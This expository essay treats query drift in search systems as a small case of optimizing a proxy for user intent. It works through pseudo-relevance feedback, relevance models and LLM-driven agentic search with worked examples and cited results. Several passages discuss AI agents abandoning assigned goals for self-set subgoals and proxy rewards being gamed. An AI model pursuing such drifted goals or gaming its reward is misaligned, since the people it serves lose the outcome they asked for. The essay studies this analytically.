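# Query drift as a small-scale case of optimizing a proxy for user intent

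## Queries, information needs and proxy objectives

Query drift is a shift in a search's topic caused by faulty rewriting of the query, not by a change in what the user wants. It is an old problem in information retrieval, the field that builds and tests search systems. *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), a section of a retrieval textbook that Stanford hosts online, illustrates it with a search about copper mines. If the top several documents are all about mines in Chile, the system treats them as a guide to what the user wants, adds words from them to the query and searches again. The new query favours documents about Chile, even if the user wanted to read about copper mining in Zambia or Arizona.

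In ordinary relevance feedback, a user marks the useful results and the system rewrites the query accordingly. In pseudo-relevance feedback, the system instead assumes that the top few documents (the feedback documents) are relevant and rewrites the query without any user confirmation. The textbook describes this technique as mostly effective and presents query drift as something that may happen, not as a recorded case.

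*Fishing for Answers* (2025) gives a more recent example, in which a language model rewrites the query. A user who had left a company three years earlier asked whether they could still recover their contributions to a housing provident fund, a workplace savings scheme. The model rewrote this as a query about regulations on time limits for withdrawal after resignation. The user had not mentioned resigning, and recovering contributions from a former employer is different from withdrawing money. The search then returned passages on standard withdrawals.

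People who oversee AI agents worry about a problem that sounds similar to query drift. An agent receives one task, adopts an intermediate aim based on what it finds, and ends up pursuing that aim instead. Whether the two problems are similar beyond how they are described depends on the details of each, starting with the information available to a search system.

### The need, the typed words and the representation

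The information need is what the user wants to find out. The system never observes it directly and receives only the typed query, which is the user's attempt to put the need into words and often gives little detail. *Information retrieval system evaluation*, from the same textbook, gives the example of a person who types "python" into a search engine. They may want to buy a snake or learn a programming language. The system can't tell which from the word alone, but the user knows and can judge the results accordingly.

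The query representation is what the system currently matches documents against. It can be a set of words, a set of weights on words, or a vector (a list of numbers). It usually starts close to the typed words, but rewriting may move it away from them, and the user may never see the difference. In the copper case, the need is to learn about copper mining and the typed query is "copper mines". After one round, the representation is something like "copper mines Chile", while the need and the typed query have not changed.

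### Match scores and relevance

A search engine ranks documents by a score for how well each one matches the representation. One simple version gives every word in the vocabulary a position in a vector and records its weight in the query and in the document. The score is then

score(q, d) = (q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …) / (length of q × length of d),

which reaches 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and falls to 0 when they share no words. Take an invented vocabulary of four words: copper, mines, Chile, Zambia. The query "copper mines" gives weight 1 to each of its two words. A document on Chilean copper mines contains copper, mines and Chile once each, and a document on Zambian ones contains copper, mines and Zambia. Both score 0.82, so the query does not favour either country. Working systems use more elaborate formulas. BM25, a standard one, gives more credit to rare words and less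 to each further repetition. Systems built on embeddings use vectors that a neural network has learned, in which texts with similar meanings lie close together even when their words differ.

A document is relevant if it addresses the user's information need, and none of these scores measures that. A document can match the words of a query very well without being relevant. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge give the example of a user who wants to know whether red wine protects the heart better than white, and who searches for the words red, wine, white, heart and attack. One document reports that at the heart of a speech was an attack on the wine lobby for playing down the role of red and white wine in drunk driving. It contains every query word but is useless to this user. According to the slides, researchers also speak loosely of judging documents against queries when they mean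 judging them against needs.

To measure relevance at all, researchers have to write the need down. A test collection holds a set of documents, a set of stated needs (fifty is the textbook's rule of thumb for a minimum) and human judgements of which documents are relevant to which need. With these in hand a researcher can calculate average precision, a score for one ranked list. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. As *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results* defines it, average precision takes the precision at each point in the list where a relevant document appears, counts zero for every relevant document that never appears, and averages over all the relevant documents:

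AP = (P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₘ) / m, for a need with m relevant documents.

Suppose four documents are relevant and a list has three of them, at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The precisions at those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, the missing document adds 0, and the average over the four is 0.54. If a rewritten query retrieves only two of the four, at ranks 2 and 5, the average falls to about 0.23. Averaging these scores over many needs gives mean average precision, the score usually reported for a system. This mean can hide large differences between needs, since one system's scores commonly range from about 0.1 on some needs to 0.7 on others.

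Researchers can calculate average precision in the laboratory because they have relevance judgements. A live search has no such judgements, so the system cannot calculate the average precision of the list it is about to show.

### Why systems rewrite queries at all

Leaving a query unchanged avoids the drift that rewriting can cause, but short queries miss many relevant documents. *Relevance feedback and query expansion* (2008) gives the example of a search for "aircraft", which should find documents that say "plane" (though not those about the woodworking tool), and a search on thermodynamics, which should find suitable discussions of heat. Retrieval researchers call this vocabulary mismatch, or the vocabulary problem, after the work of Furnas and colleagues in the 1980s. In *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication*, they studied the words people spontaneously choose for objects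 in five application areas and found surprisingly wide variation. For computer commands, the chance that two people would choose the same word for the same command was between 0.07 and 0.18. Those figures are for commands, not search queries, but a searcher and the writer of a document are in much the same position because they also choose their words independently.

Short queries make keyword matching less reliable, because a query of two words gives a document only two chances to match. Carpineto and Romano (2012), in *Automatic Query Expansion in Information Retrieval*, attribute the errors and omissions of plain keyword matching to short queries and the ambiguity of language. V, Rathee and Anand (2026), in *When More Reformulations Hurt*, still give short, ambiguous web queries as the reason why BM25 alone performs poorly. Systems therefore add words to the query. Some take them from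 a source outside the search, such as a thesaurus. A thesaurus might well lead from "aircraft" to the carpenter's plane, but that mistake does not depend on what the search has just returned. Other methods, including pseudo-relevance feedback, take the new words from documents that the current query has retrieved, so an accident of the first results can shape the next query.

### Proxy objectives and Goodhart's law

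A proxy objective is a measurable target that stands in for the real goal, usually because nobody can measure the goal itself. Maier, Maier and David (2025) write in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that in most machine learning applications, the function a developer trains a model to optimize is only a proxy for what the developer intended, because high-level human goals are hard to express mathematically. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) formalizes this gap using r* for the true objective, which nobody observes, and r̃ for the reward used in training. The proxy is misspecified whenever r̃ does not rank outputs in the same order as r*.

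That definition fits search well because a ranking is only an order. Relevance corresponds to r* and the match score to r̃. Ranking the speech about the wine lobby above a plainly worded medical article is then a small misspecification. Search therefore depends on a proxy before any query is rewritten.

The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, which holds that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose a bus company notices that its best-run routes are also the punctual ones, and starts paying drivers for punctuality. Some drivers learn to skip stops where a crowd is waiting. The buses run on time, but the company can no longer use punctuality to judge which routes serve passengers well. Retrieval has a version of this problem. The textbook calls it wrong to tune a system's weights to maximize its score on a test collection and then report that score,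 because the result overstates how well the system will do on other queries.

The law is a warning that need not hold for every measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of failure modes in advanced AI, notes that the policy that maximizes a proxy may not maximize the target, even if the two are positively correlated. It does not follow that every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimization always makes things worse. Maier and colleagues are more pessimistic, and think it plausible that under strong optimization a proxy works against its goal by default. For search, the disagreement comes down to how much optimization pressure a round or two of query rewriting applies, which may not be very much.

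### Agents, assigned goals and subgoals

Researchers don't agree on a definition of an AI agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) compare seven in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. These range from a 1995 textbook's, which covers "anything" that perceives its environment and acts on it, to recent ones that require planning over many steps. They settle on systems capable of complex, goal-directed action across several domains with limited external control. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary software, writing that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A developer fixes a conventional program's responses in advance, even if the program then runs unattended for months. An agent built on a language model works out its course of action at run time, and may revise it, based on the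 goal, its observations and the tools it has.

The assigned goal is what a person asks the agent to achieve. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that the agent sets to achieve it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe a hierarchy with broad goals at the top, more specific subgoals in the middle and executable actions at the bottom. An agent handling the housing-fund question might set subgoals of finding the rules for former employees, checking whether three years is too long, and identifying the office that handles claims. Each is reasonable as long as it helps answer the question. Finding the time limits for withdrawal also looks reasonable, but an agent could do this perfectly without helping the user.

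Classical pseudo-relevance feedback is not an agent by Foster's test, because it applies one fixed query-rewriting rule to every topic. A language model that chooses what to search for next comes much closer to passing the test.

### The comparison to be tested

Suppose the Chilean document ranks first of the two that scored 0.82 against "copper mines", and the system adds "Chile" to the query at the same weight as the other words. The Chilean document's score rises to 1.00, and the Zambian document's falls to 0.67. The search has improved by the only measure the system calculates, because its top result now matches the query perfectly. But the person who typed the query is no better off, and the system calculates nothing that would show if they were worse off. The weights in this example are made up, and how far real methods behave like this depends on how they balance the original query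 against the added words.

The hypothesis is that each round of rewriting makes the results match the current query more closely, while nothing in the loop measures how well they match the user's need, and that an agent that revises its subgoals based on its own findings can end up in the same situation. The parts of the two cases would correspond as follows.

| Search with rewriting | AI agent |
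|---|---|
| Information need | What the person wants done |
| Typed query | Assigned goal, as worded |
| Current query representation | Current subgoal or plan |
| Feedback documents | Results and observations so far |
| Match score | The agent's measure of progress on the subgoal |

A table like this is easy to draw up and proves little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example of an analogy in which the match is exact but has no bearing on the conclusion. Among swans, "has the same colour as" behaves logically just as "is congruent with" does among line segments. Swans of one colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines gather in groups as well.

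Nothing there connects the shared features to the thing inferred. The philosopher Paul Bartha, whose account the encyclopedia describes, requires such a connection in the better-known case, and reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the other case, with no critical difference that would prevent it. For query drift, this means showing that searches go astray because the system rewrites queries from unchecked results, and that particular remedies work because they interrupt that process. It also means finding the same process in agents. If agents abandon their assigned goals mainly for some other reason, such as habits learned in training, then "drift" is a figure of speech and there is no special reason to favor the retrieval remedies. Even a sound analogy may show only that a remedy is worth trying on agents.

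Query drift may differ from other cases of proxy optimization in important ways. In the bus example, behaviour changes to satisfy a fixed measure, whereas query rewriting changes the measure itself, because the system scores documents against the query it has just rewritten. It is also unclear whether a system that applies a fixed formula once or twice is optimizing anything. Finally, mistakes in query rewriting are easier to undo. A bad query leaves the document collection unchanged, and the system can run the original query again, but an agent that has sent an email or deleted files may be unable to reverse the action.

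## How automatic feedback moves a query

A system that uses pseudo-relevance feedback searches twice and shows the user only the second list of results. It first runs the typed query and takes the top k results as its feedback documents. It then extracts words that are frequent in these documents but not common across the whole collection. It adds those words to the query, gives every word in the enlarged query a weight, and searches again.

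The number of documents and words used varies widely between studies. *LLM-Assisted Pseudo-Relevance Feedback* (Otero and Parapar, 2026) tried using the top 5 to 100 documents and kept between 5 and 30 words. *A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (Jedidi, 2026) used the top eight documents and up to 128 words.

Most of these steps are routine calculation, but the assumption that the top k documents are relevant is a guess. Albishre (2026), in *Breaking the Top-k Assumption in Pseudo-Relevance Feedback*, describes it as treating a document's rank as a reliable proxy for its usefulness as feedback, and notes that researchers have seldom tested it directly. The system already used the match score as a proxy for relevance when it ranked the documents, and it now uses that ranking as evidence of what the user wants.

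### Rocchio's update

The best-known rule for reweighting a query is older than blind feedback and was designed for documents that someone had already sorted into relevant and nonrelevant. Harman's *Relevance Feedback and Other Query Modification Techniques* traces it to experiments that Joseph Rocchio published in 1965, using an early retrieval system called SMART. The first tests, on a very small collection, gave very positive results. In those tests, a new word could enter the query only if it occurred in at least half of the relevant documents and in more relevant documents than nonrelevant ones.

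In the form that Stanford NLP's *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* gives, the update is

new query = α × (original query) + β × (mean of the relevant documents) − γ × (mean of the nonrelevant documents),

where the query and the documents are vectors of word weights. The first weight, α, keeps the user's own words in the query. The second, β, moves the query towards the centroid (the mean vector) of the relevant documents, and γ moves it away from the centroid of the nonrelevant ones. Reasonable values are 1, 0.75 and 0.15, with γ the smallest because positive feedback turns out to be much more valuable than negative. If the subtraction leaves a word with a negative weight, the system sets that weight to zero.

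Blind feedback keeps the formula but treats the top k documents as the relevant ones. Nobody has marked any document as nonrelevant, so γ is usually 0. Lavrenko and Allan report in *Real-time Query Expansion in Relevance Models* that researchers often set both α and β to 1. This is a strange choice by the textbook's reasoning, in which the weights balance trust in the judged documents against trust in the query, and having many judged documents justifies a higher β. Blind feedback has none, yet its β is often higher than the textbook's 0.75. For retrievers that use learned vectors, Jedidi follows earlier work in weighting the documents at 0.6 and the query at 0.4.

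### The relevance model

The other standard method estimates word probabilities. In *Relevance-Based Language Models*, Lavrenko and Croft treat the query and the relevant documents as samples of words from the same unknown source. Given the query words already drawn, they estimate the probability that the next word will be w. If the relevant documents were known, one could count how often w occurs in them. They aren't known in a live search, so Lavrenko and Croft estimate the probability from the query and the documents it retrieves.

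The estimate for a query Q is

P(w|Q) = Σ P(w|D) × P(D|Q), summed over the documents D.

The first factor, P(w|D), is the document's model, roughly the share of the document's words that are w. The method smooths this share using word frequencies from the whole collection, so a word missing from a document still gets a small probability. The second factor, P(D|Q), is the document's weight. It is higher when the document's model makes the query words more probable, and the weights add up to 1. The estimate is therefore a weighted mean of the document models. For example, if two documents have weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and "shuttle" makes up 5% of the first and does not occur in the second, the estimate for "shuttle" is 4%, ignoring smoothing.

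Lavrenko and Croft limited the sum to the 50 top-ranked documents. For the query "Rats in Space", a close variant of this formula gave 0.062 to "rat", 0.030 to "space", 0.020 to "shuttle" and 0.018 to "columbia", the name of a space shuttle. The last two words were not in the query, but both are sensible additions.

Lavrenko and Allan rearranged the formula to show that a second search using the relevance model ranks documents by their average similarity to the first search's results, with each result weighted by P(D|Q). Rocchio's update does much the same, since its score for a document combines the document's match with the original query and its average match with the feedback documents.

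The relevance model has a safeguard that Rocchio's rule lacks: it gives less weight to documents that match the query less well. But the weight still measures fit to the query, so if the best-matching documents are all off topic, they dominate the average. RM3, the version in common use, also mixes the original query back in.

### A worked example

Suppose a user wants to know about recycling tires for their rubber and types "recycling tires". The collection has three documents and a vocabulary of four words. All the numbers are invented.

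| | recycling | tires | plastic | rubber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information need | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Typed query | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Document P1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Document P2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Document R | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

P1 and P2 are about recycling plastic, and R is the relevant document. The first row is only for the reader, because the system has no access to it.

The system scales every vector to length 1 and scores each document by its cosine with the query. P2 scores 0.63, P1 scores 0.50 and R scores 0.43. R is the only document that contains both query words, but it comes last because most of its weight is on "rubber", which the user did not type. The system then takes the top two documents as feedback and adds their centroid, (0.80, 0, 0.58, 0), to the current query with equal weight. It scales the sum back to length 1 and searches again. The second round repeats these steps,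 starting with the query from the first round.

| | Typed query | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on "recycling" | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Weight on "tires" | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Weight on "plastic" | 0 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Mean score of the top two | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Score of R | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Query's cosine with the need | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The word "tires" loses about 70% of its weight, although the system never removes it from the query. "Rubber" never enters because neither feedback document contains it. If the rounds continued, the query would settle on the average of P1 and P2, the documents the first search happened to rank highest, so this kind of drift has a limit. The mean score of the top two would approach 0.99, while R's score would fall towards 0.24 and the query's cosine with the need towards 0.47.

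The rising mean score does not show whether the search is improving. Each round turns the query towards the average of the feedback documents, so their mean score has to rise, whatever they are about. It would also have risen with good feedback. If the user had marked R as relevant and the system had used R alone, one round of the same formula would have raised R's score from 0.43 to 0.84, and the query's cosine with the need from 0.82 to more than 0.99.

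Although the numbers fall, the order of the three documents is P2, P1, R in every round, so a user reading the list would notice no change. The harm appears when the collection holds more documents like the ones the system fed back. A fourth document about plastic bottles, with the vector (1, 0, 2, 0), would score 0.32 against the typed query, below R. After one round it would score 0.68, moving R from third place to fourth and lowering average precision from 0.33 to 0.25.

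The outcome also depends on the match score. Lavrenko and Croft's first search multiplies the probabilities of the query words, which heavily penalizes a document that never mentions tires. On the three original documents, this search would rank R first and give it the largest weight in the relevance model. Because the example was built to drift, it can illustrate how drift happens, but measuring how much drift matters requires tests on real queries.

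### What poor feedback costs

Drift also happens with real queries. In *Improving Automatic Query Expansion*, Mitra, Singhal and Buckley (1998) blame it on "improper expansion". When they chose the feedback documents more carefully, they often prevented the drift that blind expansion had caused, and average precision improved substantially.

How much feedback helps depends heavily on the first results. Lavrenko and Allan write that a rewritten query is better on average, and may be substantially better if the original query did reasonably well. If the original did badly, feedback could easily be misdirected and make the results worse.

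Some nonrelevant documents do no harm because they are on the right subject, even though they don't meet the user's need. A report on storing old tires would not give the cost of recycling them, but it would contain much of the right vocabulary. P1 and P2 in the worked example don't help in this way because they are about a different subject.

Good average performance does little for users whose first results are poor, even though their results most need improving. A live system can't identify these users because nobody has judged the documents it found. Lavrenko and Allan note that a system would do substantially better if it could always predict when to expand a query, but they describe such predictions as unreliable at the time.

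Otero and Parapar measured how much the wrong feedback documents harm retrieval by keeping the formula the same and changing only the feedback. They compared ordinary RM3 with an "oracle" version, which used human relevance judgements to pick out the relevant documents among the top k and ignored the rest. These are the average precision scores on four test collections.

| Test collection | No feedback | Blind RM3 | Oracle RM3 |
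|---|---|---|---|
| AP88–89 | 0.221 | 0.292 | 0.385 |
| ROBUST04 | 0.183 | 0.200 | 0.275 |
| WT10G | 0.152 | 0.159 | 0.283 |
| DL-20 | 0.329 | 0.337 | 0.435 |

Blind feedback improved the average on all four collections. On AP88–89 it achieved 43% of the oracle's gain, but on WT10G, a collection of web pages, it achieved only 5%. The formula could have produced a much larger gain on WT10G, but the system couldn't separate the good documents from the bad ones.

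The gap probably overstates how much guessing hurts the results. Harman warns in a survey that documents used as feedback climb in the next ranking because the new query contains their words. A search that feeds back known relevant documents therefore gets a better score even if it finds nothing new. Early studies of relevance feedback reported spectacular gains partly for this reason, and later studies removed the documents the user had already seen from both rankings before scoring them. The oracle has the same advantage. Otero and Parapar also tuned its settings separately, so it may not have used the same k as the blind version. Still, Mitra and colleagues prevented drift by using better feedback documents, which also suggests that guessing hurts the results.

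### When the average falls too

Blind expansion became popular because it raised average performance, and in word-based search it still tends to. On four news collections, Lavrenko and Allan measured gains of 8% to 27% from the relevance model. More recently, Jedidi compared methods on 13 search tasks, using a score out of 100 that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first 20 results. BM25 alone averaged 36.5, and blind feedback raised this to 38.7 with RM3 and 37.3 with Rocchio's update. Rocchio's effect varied widely by task. It raised the score from 33.8 to 39.7 for finding counter-arguments but lowered it on six of the 13 tasks, including a drop from 26.0 to 21.8 for answering financial questions.

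Search with learned vectors fared worse. Rocchio's update lowered the average score for both versions of the Contriever retriever that Jedidi tested, from 30.4 to 28.5 and from 40.4 to 36.7. The stronger version's score fell on 12 of the 13 tasks. One possible reason is that a word-based system can use only some of the words in a feedback document, whereas a learned vector represents the whole document, including parts unrelated to the query.

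The number of feedback documents also matters, though its effect depends on the method. *Directional Posterior Feedback Fusion for Query Reformulation in Dense Retrieval* (2026) varied the number from 1 to 20 in search with learned vectors. Blind feedback often did worse than no feedback, and its results generally declined as the number grew, because documents further down the list are less likely to be relevant. Lavrenko and Allan's relevance model, by contrast, improved steadily as they added documents, though with only ten it did worse than the plain query on three of the four collections. Their method gives lower-ranked documents less influence, which may be why the extra ones did no harm.

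### More than one round

Blind feedback normally stops after one rewrite. The most direct evidence on what happens when it continues comes from *Better than the Real Thing?* (Kurland, Lee and Domshlak, 2006), which replaces the query with the documents it retrieved instead of adding words to the query. The system then searches for the documents that best match these "pseudo-queries", and the documents it finds become the pseudo-queries for the next round.

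Using retrieved documents as new queries can help because a query of two to five words may mention only some aspects of what the user wants. A relevant document may mention the others, and so lead to further relevant documents that share few words with the original query. But a nonrelevant document that ranks well in the first round also becomes a query in the second, and it retrieves documents like itself. Kurland and colleagues warn that such early contamination can seriously skew the later pseudo-queries.

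One method gives a document credit for every pseudo-query that it matches especially well, and more credit if that pseudo-query has a high weight. In tests on three collections with up to five rounds, average precision with no step to counter drift was 0.228, 0.285 and 0.216, compared with 0.207, 0.243 and 0.217 for a single ordinary search. So discarding the user's words entirely improved the results on two collections and left them almost unchanged on the third. But these scores came from a small number of rounds, where the method performed best. Combining the final scores with each document's match to the original query raised average precision to 0.245, 0.303 and 0.230, and the method then performed best with more rounds.

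Another precaution, keeping only the highest-scoring documents after each round as pseudo-queries for the next, made the results worse. The scores were based on the current pseudo-queries rather than the original query. Average precision fell to 0.197, 0.269 and 0.168. On the third collection, the share of relevant documents that the search found fell from 53% to 32%.

These results are weaker evidence about repetition than they appear. Kurland and colleagues chose the settings, including the number of rounds, that gave the best average precision on the same queries they report results for. They say where the best number of rounds fell but don't give a score for each round, so readers can't see how quickly the results deteriorated after that.

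Other experiments suggest that repeating feedback is harmless, or even useful, when something besides the current query's own ranking decides which documents count as relevant. *Relevance Feedback Revisited* (Harman, 1992) found that several rounds of feedback based on documents known to be relevant were highly effective. *ReFIT* (2023) uses no human judgements, but a reranker (a slower and more accurate model) rescores the results before each update of the query. On a collection of papers about COVID-19, recall (the share of relevant documents that appear in the first 100 results) rose from 40.7% to 51.5% after one round, 54.5% after two and 55.8% after three. Gains on the other seven collections were smaller, and most of the benefit came in the first round or two, but recall after three rounds was never lower than without feedback.

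Real relevance judgements reduce the risk of drift but don't remove it. *Revisiting Iterative Relevance Feedback for Document and Passage Retrieval* (2018) examined searches that learn from a few judged results at a time. One method of repeatedly updating the query suffered severe topic drift and did much worse than a version that returned to the original query in each round. Relevant documents also discuss other subjects, and a system with little text to learn from may be unable to separate those from the subject the user cares about.

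## What changes when a language model writes the queries

Pseudo-relevance feedback can only add words that occur in its feedback documents, but a language model can take words from the user's question, earlier in the conversation, previous search results or what it learned in training. It can also leave out the user's own words altogether.

Developers use language models to write queries in two main ways. In one-shot expansion, the model adds text to the query before the search and plays no further part. In agentic search, the model writes a query, reads the results and decides whether to search again. One-shot expansion has no feedback loop, so any drift it causes must come from something other than feedback.

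### Expansion before the search

The model usually writes either a list of related keywords or an invented passage that answers the query, and the system adds this text to the query. An invented passage can help even if its facts are wrong, because it tends to use the vocabulary of real answers. The survey *Query Expansion in the Age of Pre-trained and Large Language Models* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) reports that Query2doc, one method of this kind, produced gains of 3% to 15% on standard web-search tests.

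Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023), in *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, tested eleven ways of expanding queries or documents on 24 retrieval models, mostly using GPT-3.5 to write the text. Expansion improved weak models' results and generally worsened strong models' results. On one set of web queries, expansion with invented passages raised a weak model's score from 38.4 to 57.2 but lowered a strong model's from 71.7 to 67.7, on a 100-point scale that rewards relevant documents near the top of the first ten results. The main exception was very long queries, where rewriting generally helped, typically by shortening the query.

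They then examined 30 cases in which expansion had made the results worse. Two were due to gaps in the relevance judgements. In the other 28, the new text had either diluted the query with irrelevant terms or introduced mistaken keywords that made irrelevant documents look relevant. For a question about using bitcoins as collateral, the expansion added the phrase "Home Equity Line of Credit", and a document containing that phrase then ranked above the relevant one. Adding "Chile" to "copper mines" has much the same effect.

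Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, examined when this happens. They first asked the model each question to find out whether it knew the answer, then had it expand the query without seeing any search results. On web-search queries with BM25, expansion with a generated answer raised the score by 4.0 points when the model knew the real answer and lowered it by 1.1 when it did not. With the learned-vector retriever Contriever, the score fell in both cases, by 8.2 and 14.1 points respectively. On another set of factual questions, however, BM25 gained 7.4 points from expansion even when the model had the answer wrong.

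Most of the harm came from "what" and "who" questions. Invented answers to these often contain proper nouns, which retrieval models weight heavily, so a wrong name can pull the search towards the wrong person or place. Asking the language model only to rephrase the query was safer with BM25, because rephrasing takes less knowledge than answering.

Ambiguous queries cause a different problem. If a user types "python", a model may well add words about programming, which helps most users but worsens the results for anyone looking for the snake. Abe and colleagues tested this with queries that had at least four possible meanings, and ranked the meanings by how often people view their Wikipedia pages. Expansion generally helped or did no harm for the popular meanings, but worked less well for the rarer ones.

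They also tested web topics with four or more subtopics. Adding keywords raised BM25's score for the first ten results from 44.1 to 55.4, but the share of relevant documents in the first 100 fell from 58.8% to 41.4%. The top of the list improved while the search lost many documents that other users would have wanted. (These scores leave out documents that nobody had judged, so they are better for comparing methods than for measuring quality.)

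Both studies used models far weaker than current ones, which can answer many more questions. But more factual knowledge does not reveal which python the user means. Abe and colleagues' tests also show that a search can drift without feedback documents. When a language model writes the query, its guess about what the user wants is a cause of drift separate from the unchecked results used in pseudo-relevance feedback.

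### The agentic search loop

Agentic search brings the results back in. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, describe a typical loop:

1. The model reasons in writing about the question and what it still needs to know.
2. It writes a search query between two markers.
3. The program running the model detects the markers, runs the search and pastes the top results into the text.
4. The model continues from there and either searches again or gives its final answer.

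The loop ends when the model answers or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

In repeated pseudo-relevance feedback, each round starts from the previous round's query, which is why "tires" kept losing weight in the tire-recycling example. An agent writes each query afresh, with the user's question still in the text it reads, so it can go back to the user's words at any point, though it doesn't have to. The retriever usually receives only the latest query, so any part of the question missing from that query doesn't affect the ranking.

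### What the retriever maximizes and what the agent learns

The retriever in this loop does what it always did and ranks documents by their similarity to the current query. The agent has a different objective. Jin and colleagues trained theirs by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward was

r = EM(predicted answer, correct answer),

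where EM, for exact match, is 1 if the final answer is the same string as the correct one and 0 otherwise. Training maximizes the average reward minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Match scores do not enter the reward, and neither does the relevance of the retrieved documents. The researchers also exclude the retrieved text from the training signal, so the model learns from the words it wrote and not from the pages it happened to read.

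Across seven question-answering datasets, this training improved results over other ways of combining a model with search by an average of 41% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% for a 3-billion-parameter model. *ReSearch* (2025) describes a similar agent whose reward gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one, plus credit for following the required format.

Such an agent optimizes more than its current query because its training reward depends on the final answer, a check that pseudo-relevance feedback lacks. A query about withdrawing housing-fund money may retrieve passages that match it perfectly, but it receives no reward if the final answer is wrong.

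Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, reward the search results instead of the final answer. Their model rewrites a query once, and its reward is

r = metric(results of the rewritten query, target for the original query) + format reward.

The metric might be recall of documents known to be relevant to the original query. The system searches with the new query but scores the results against the original, so the model isn't rewarded for writing a query that merely fits its own results.

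In searches for medical publications, the users' original queries retrieved 10.4% of the relevant documents within the first 3,000 results. The best earlier method retrieved 24.7%, and the trained model's queries retrieved 65.1%. Rewrites by models without this training sometimes made retrieval worse. On a set of health questions, GPT-4o's rewrites lowered BM25's score from 32.5 to 21.8, while the much smaller trained model's rewrites raised it to 34.7.

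| Part of the system | What it maximizes | What the score depends on | When the score is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Match score | Current query | Every search |
| *DeepRetrieval* model | Quality of the results | Documents or answers known to suit the original query | Training only |
| *Search-R1* agent | Exact match of the final answer | Known correct answer | Training only |

The last column shows a limit on how much these rewards can reduce drift. A live search has no correct answer to check against, so the agent relies on habits that were rewarded in training on other questions. It stops when it writes a final answer, and nothing in the loop tests whether that answer serves the user. The habits may work well on questions that resemble the training questions, but the housing-fund question may not resemble them closely, because its answer is a legal explanation rather than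 a name or a date.

Exact match is also a proxy. An agent that remembers the answer from earlier training gets full credit even if its searches were irrelevant, and one that gives a correct answer in different words gets none. Exact match is still much closer to what the user wants than a retrieval match score is.

### What free rewriting costs and gains

*Fishing for Answers*, the source of the housing-fund example, reports the most direct test of an agent that writes its own queries. The researchers prepared 1,000 questions about a collection of more than 40,000 government documents. They sorted the questions into four levels by whether finding the evidence and answering the question each require reasoning. Finding the evidence requires reasoning only at levels 3 and 4.

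The baseline searches once with the user's own words and gives the top five passages to a language model, Qwen3-32B. The agent uses the same model but writes its own queries for up to five rounds and gets five passages from each search. The researchers then added two features to the agent, one after the other. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 100.

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Average |
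|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the user's words | 89.5 | 88.5 | 76.0 | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| Agent writing its own queries | 86.5 | 86.0 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 83.5 |
| Agent plus a search with the user's words | 90.0 | 89.5 | 84.0 | 82.5 | 86.5 |
| The same plus a tool for deleting passages | 91.5 | 91.0 | 88.5 | 89.0 | 90.0 |

(The paper prints 87.5 as the average in the third row, but the four scores average 86.5.)

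Free rewriting lost 3.0 points at level 1 and gained 10.5 at level 4. The researchers attribute the loss to query drift, because an easy question is often already a good query and rewriting can only move it away from what the user meant. In the housing-fund case, the model first wrote a query about withdrawal time limits, then one about the conditions under which employees who had resigned could withdraw money. The second query kept the mistake in the first and made it more specific.

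The model wrote that first query before it saw any search results, so no feedback document could have suggested "withdrawal". The error came from the model's reading of the question, as in one-shot expansion. The later search may have reinforced the error, but the paper does not show the passages the agent read between its two queries.

The first added feature is a fallback search, which runs the user's exact words alongside the agent's query in the first round only and gives the agent both sets of results. This raised the scores at levels 1 and 2 by 3.5 points each, bringing them slightly above the baseline, and helped less at levels 3 and 4. Because the fallback acts only in the first round, this improvement is consistent with most of the harm coming from the first query. The complete system also averaged only 1.22 searches per question at level 1, which leaves little room for drift to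 build up over several rounds.

Some of the gain may come from the fallback search giving the agent more passages to read, rather than from the user's words. The researchers did not test this by running a second search with some other query. They also illustrate drift with one example and do not count how many of the wrong answers it caused.

Extra evidence clearly mattered in a separate experiment, in which the system kept the user's words, searched once and retrieved as many passages as fit within a fixed length limit. It averaged 87.5 and beat the freely rewriting agent at all four levels. Adding a simple filter that checks details such as years and places against the question raised the average to 91.0, a point above the best agent. Using a language model to crop irrelevant text from the passages helped less, averaging 88.5 on its own and 89.0 with the filter. So on these documents, the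 system could achieve most of the agent's gains on hard questions without rewriting the query.

The tool for deleting passages addresses a different failure, in which the agent stops searching too soon. To measure this, the researchers padded the first results with irrelevant passages and kept the evidence incomplete. The agent searched again 95% of the time when it had 3,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to read, 50% of the time with 9,000, and 25% with 12,000. Letting the agent delete passages it didn't need raised scores by 4.5 points at level 3, 6.5 points at level 4, and 1.5 points each at levels 1 and 2.

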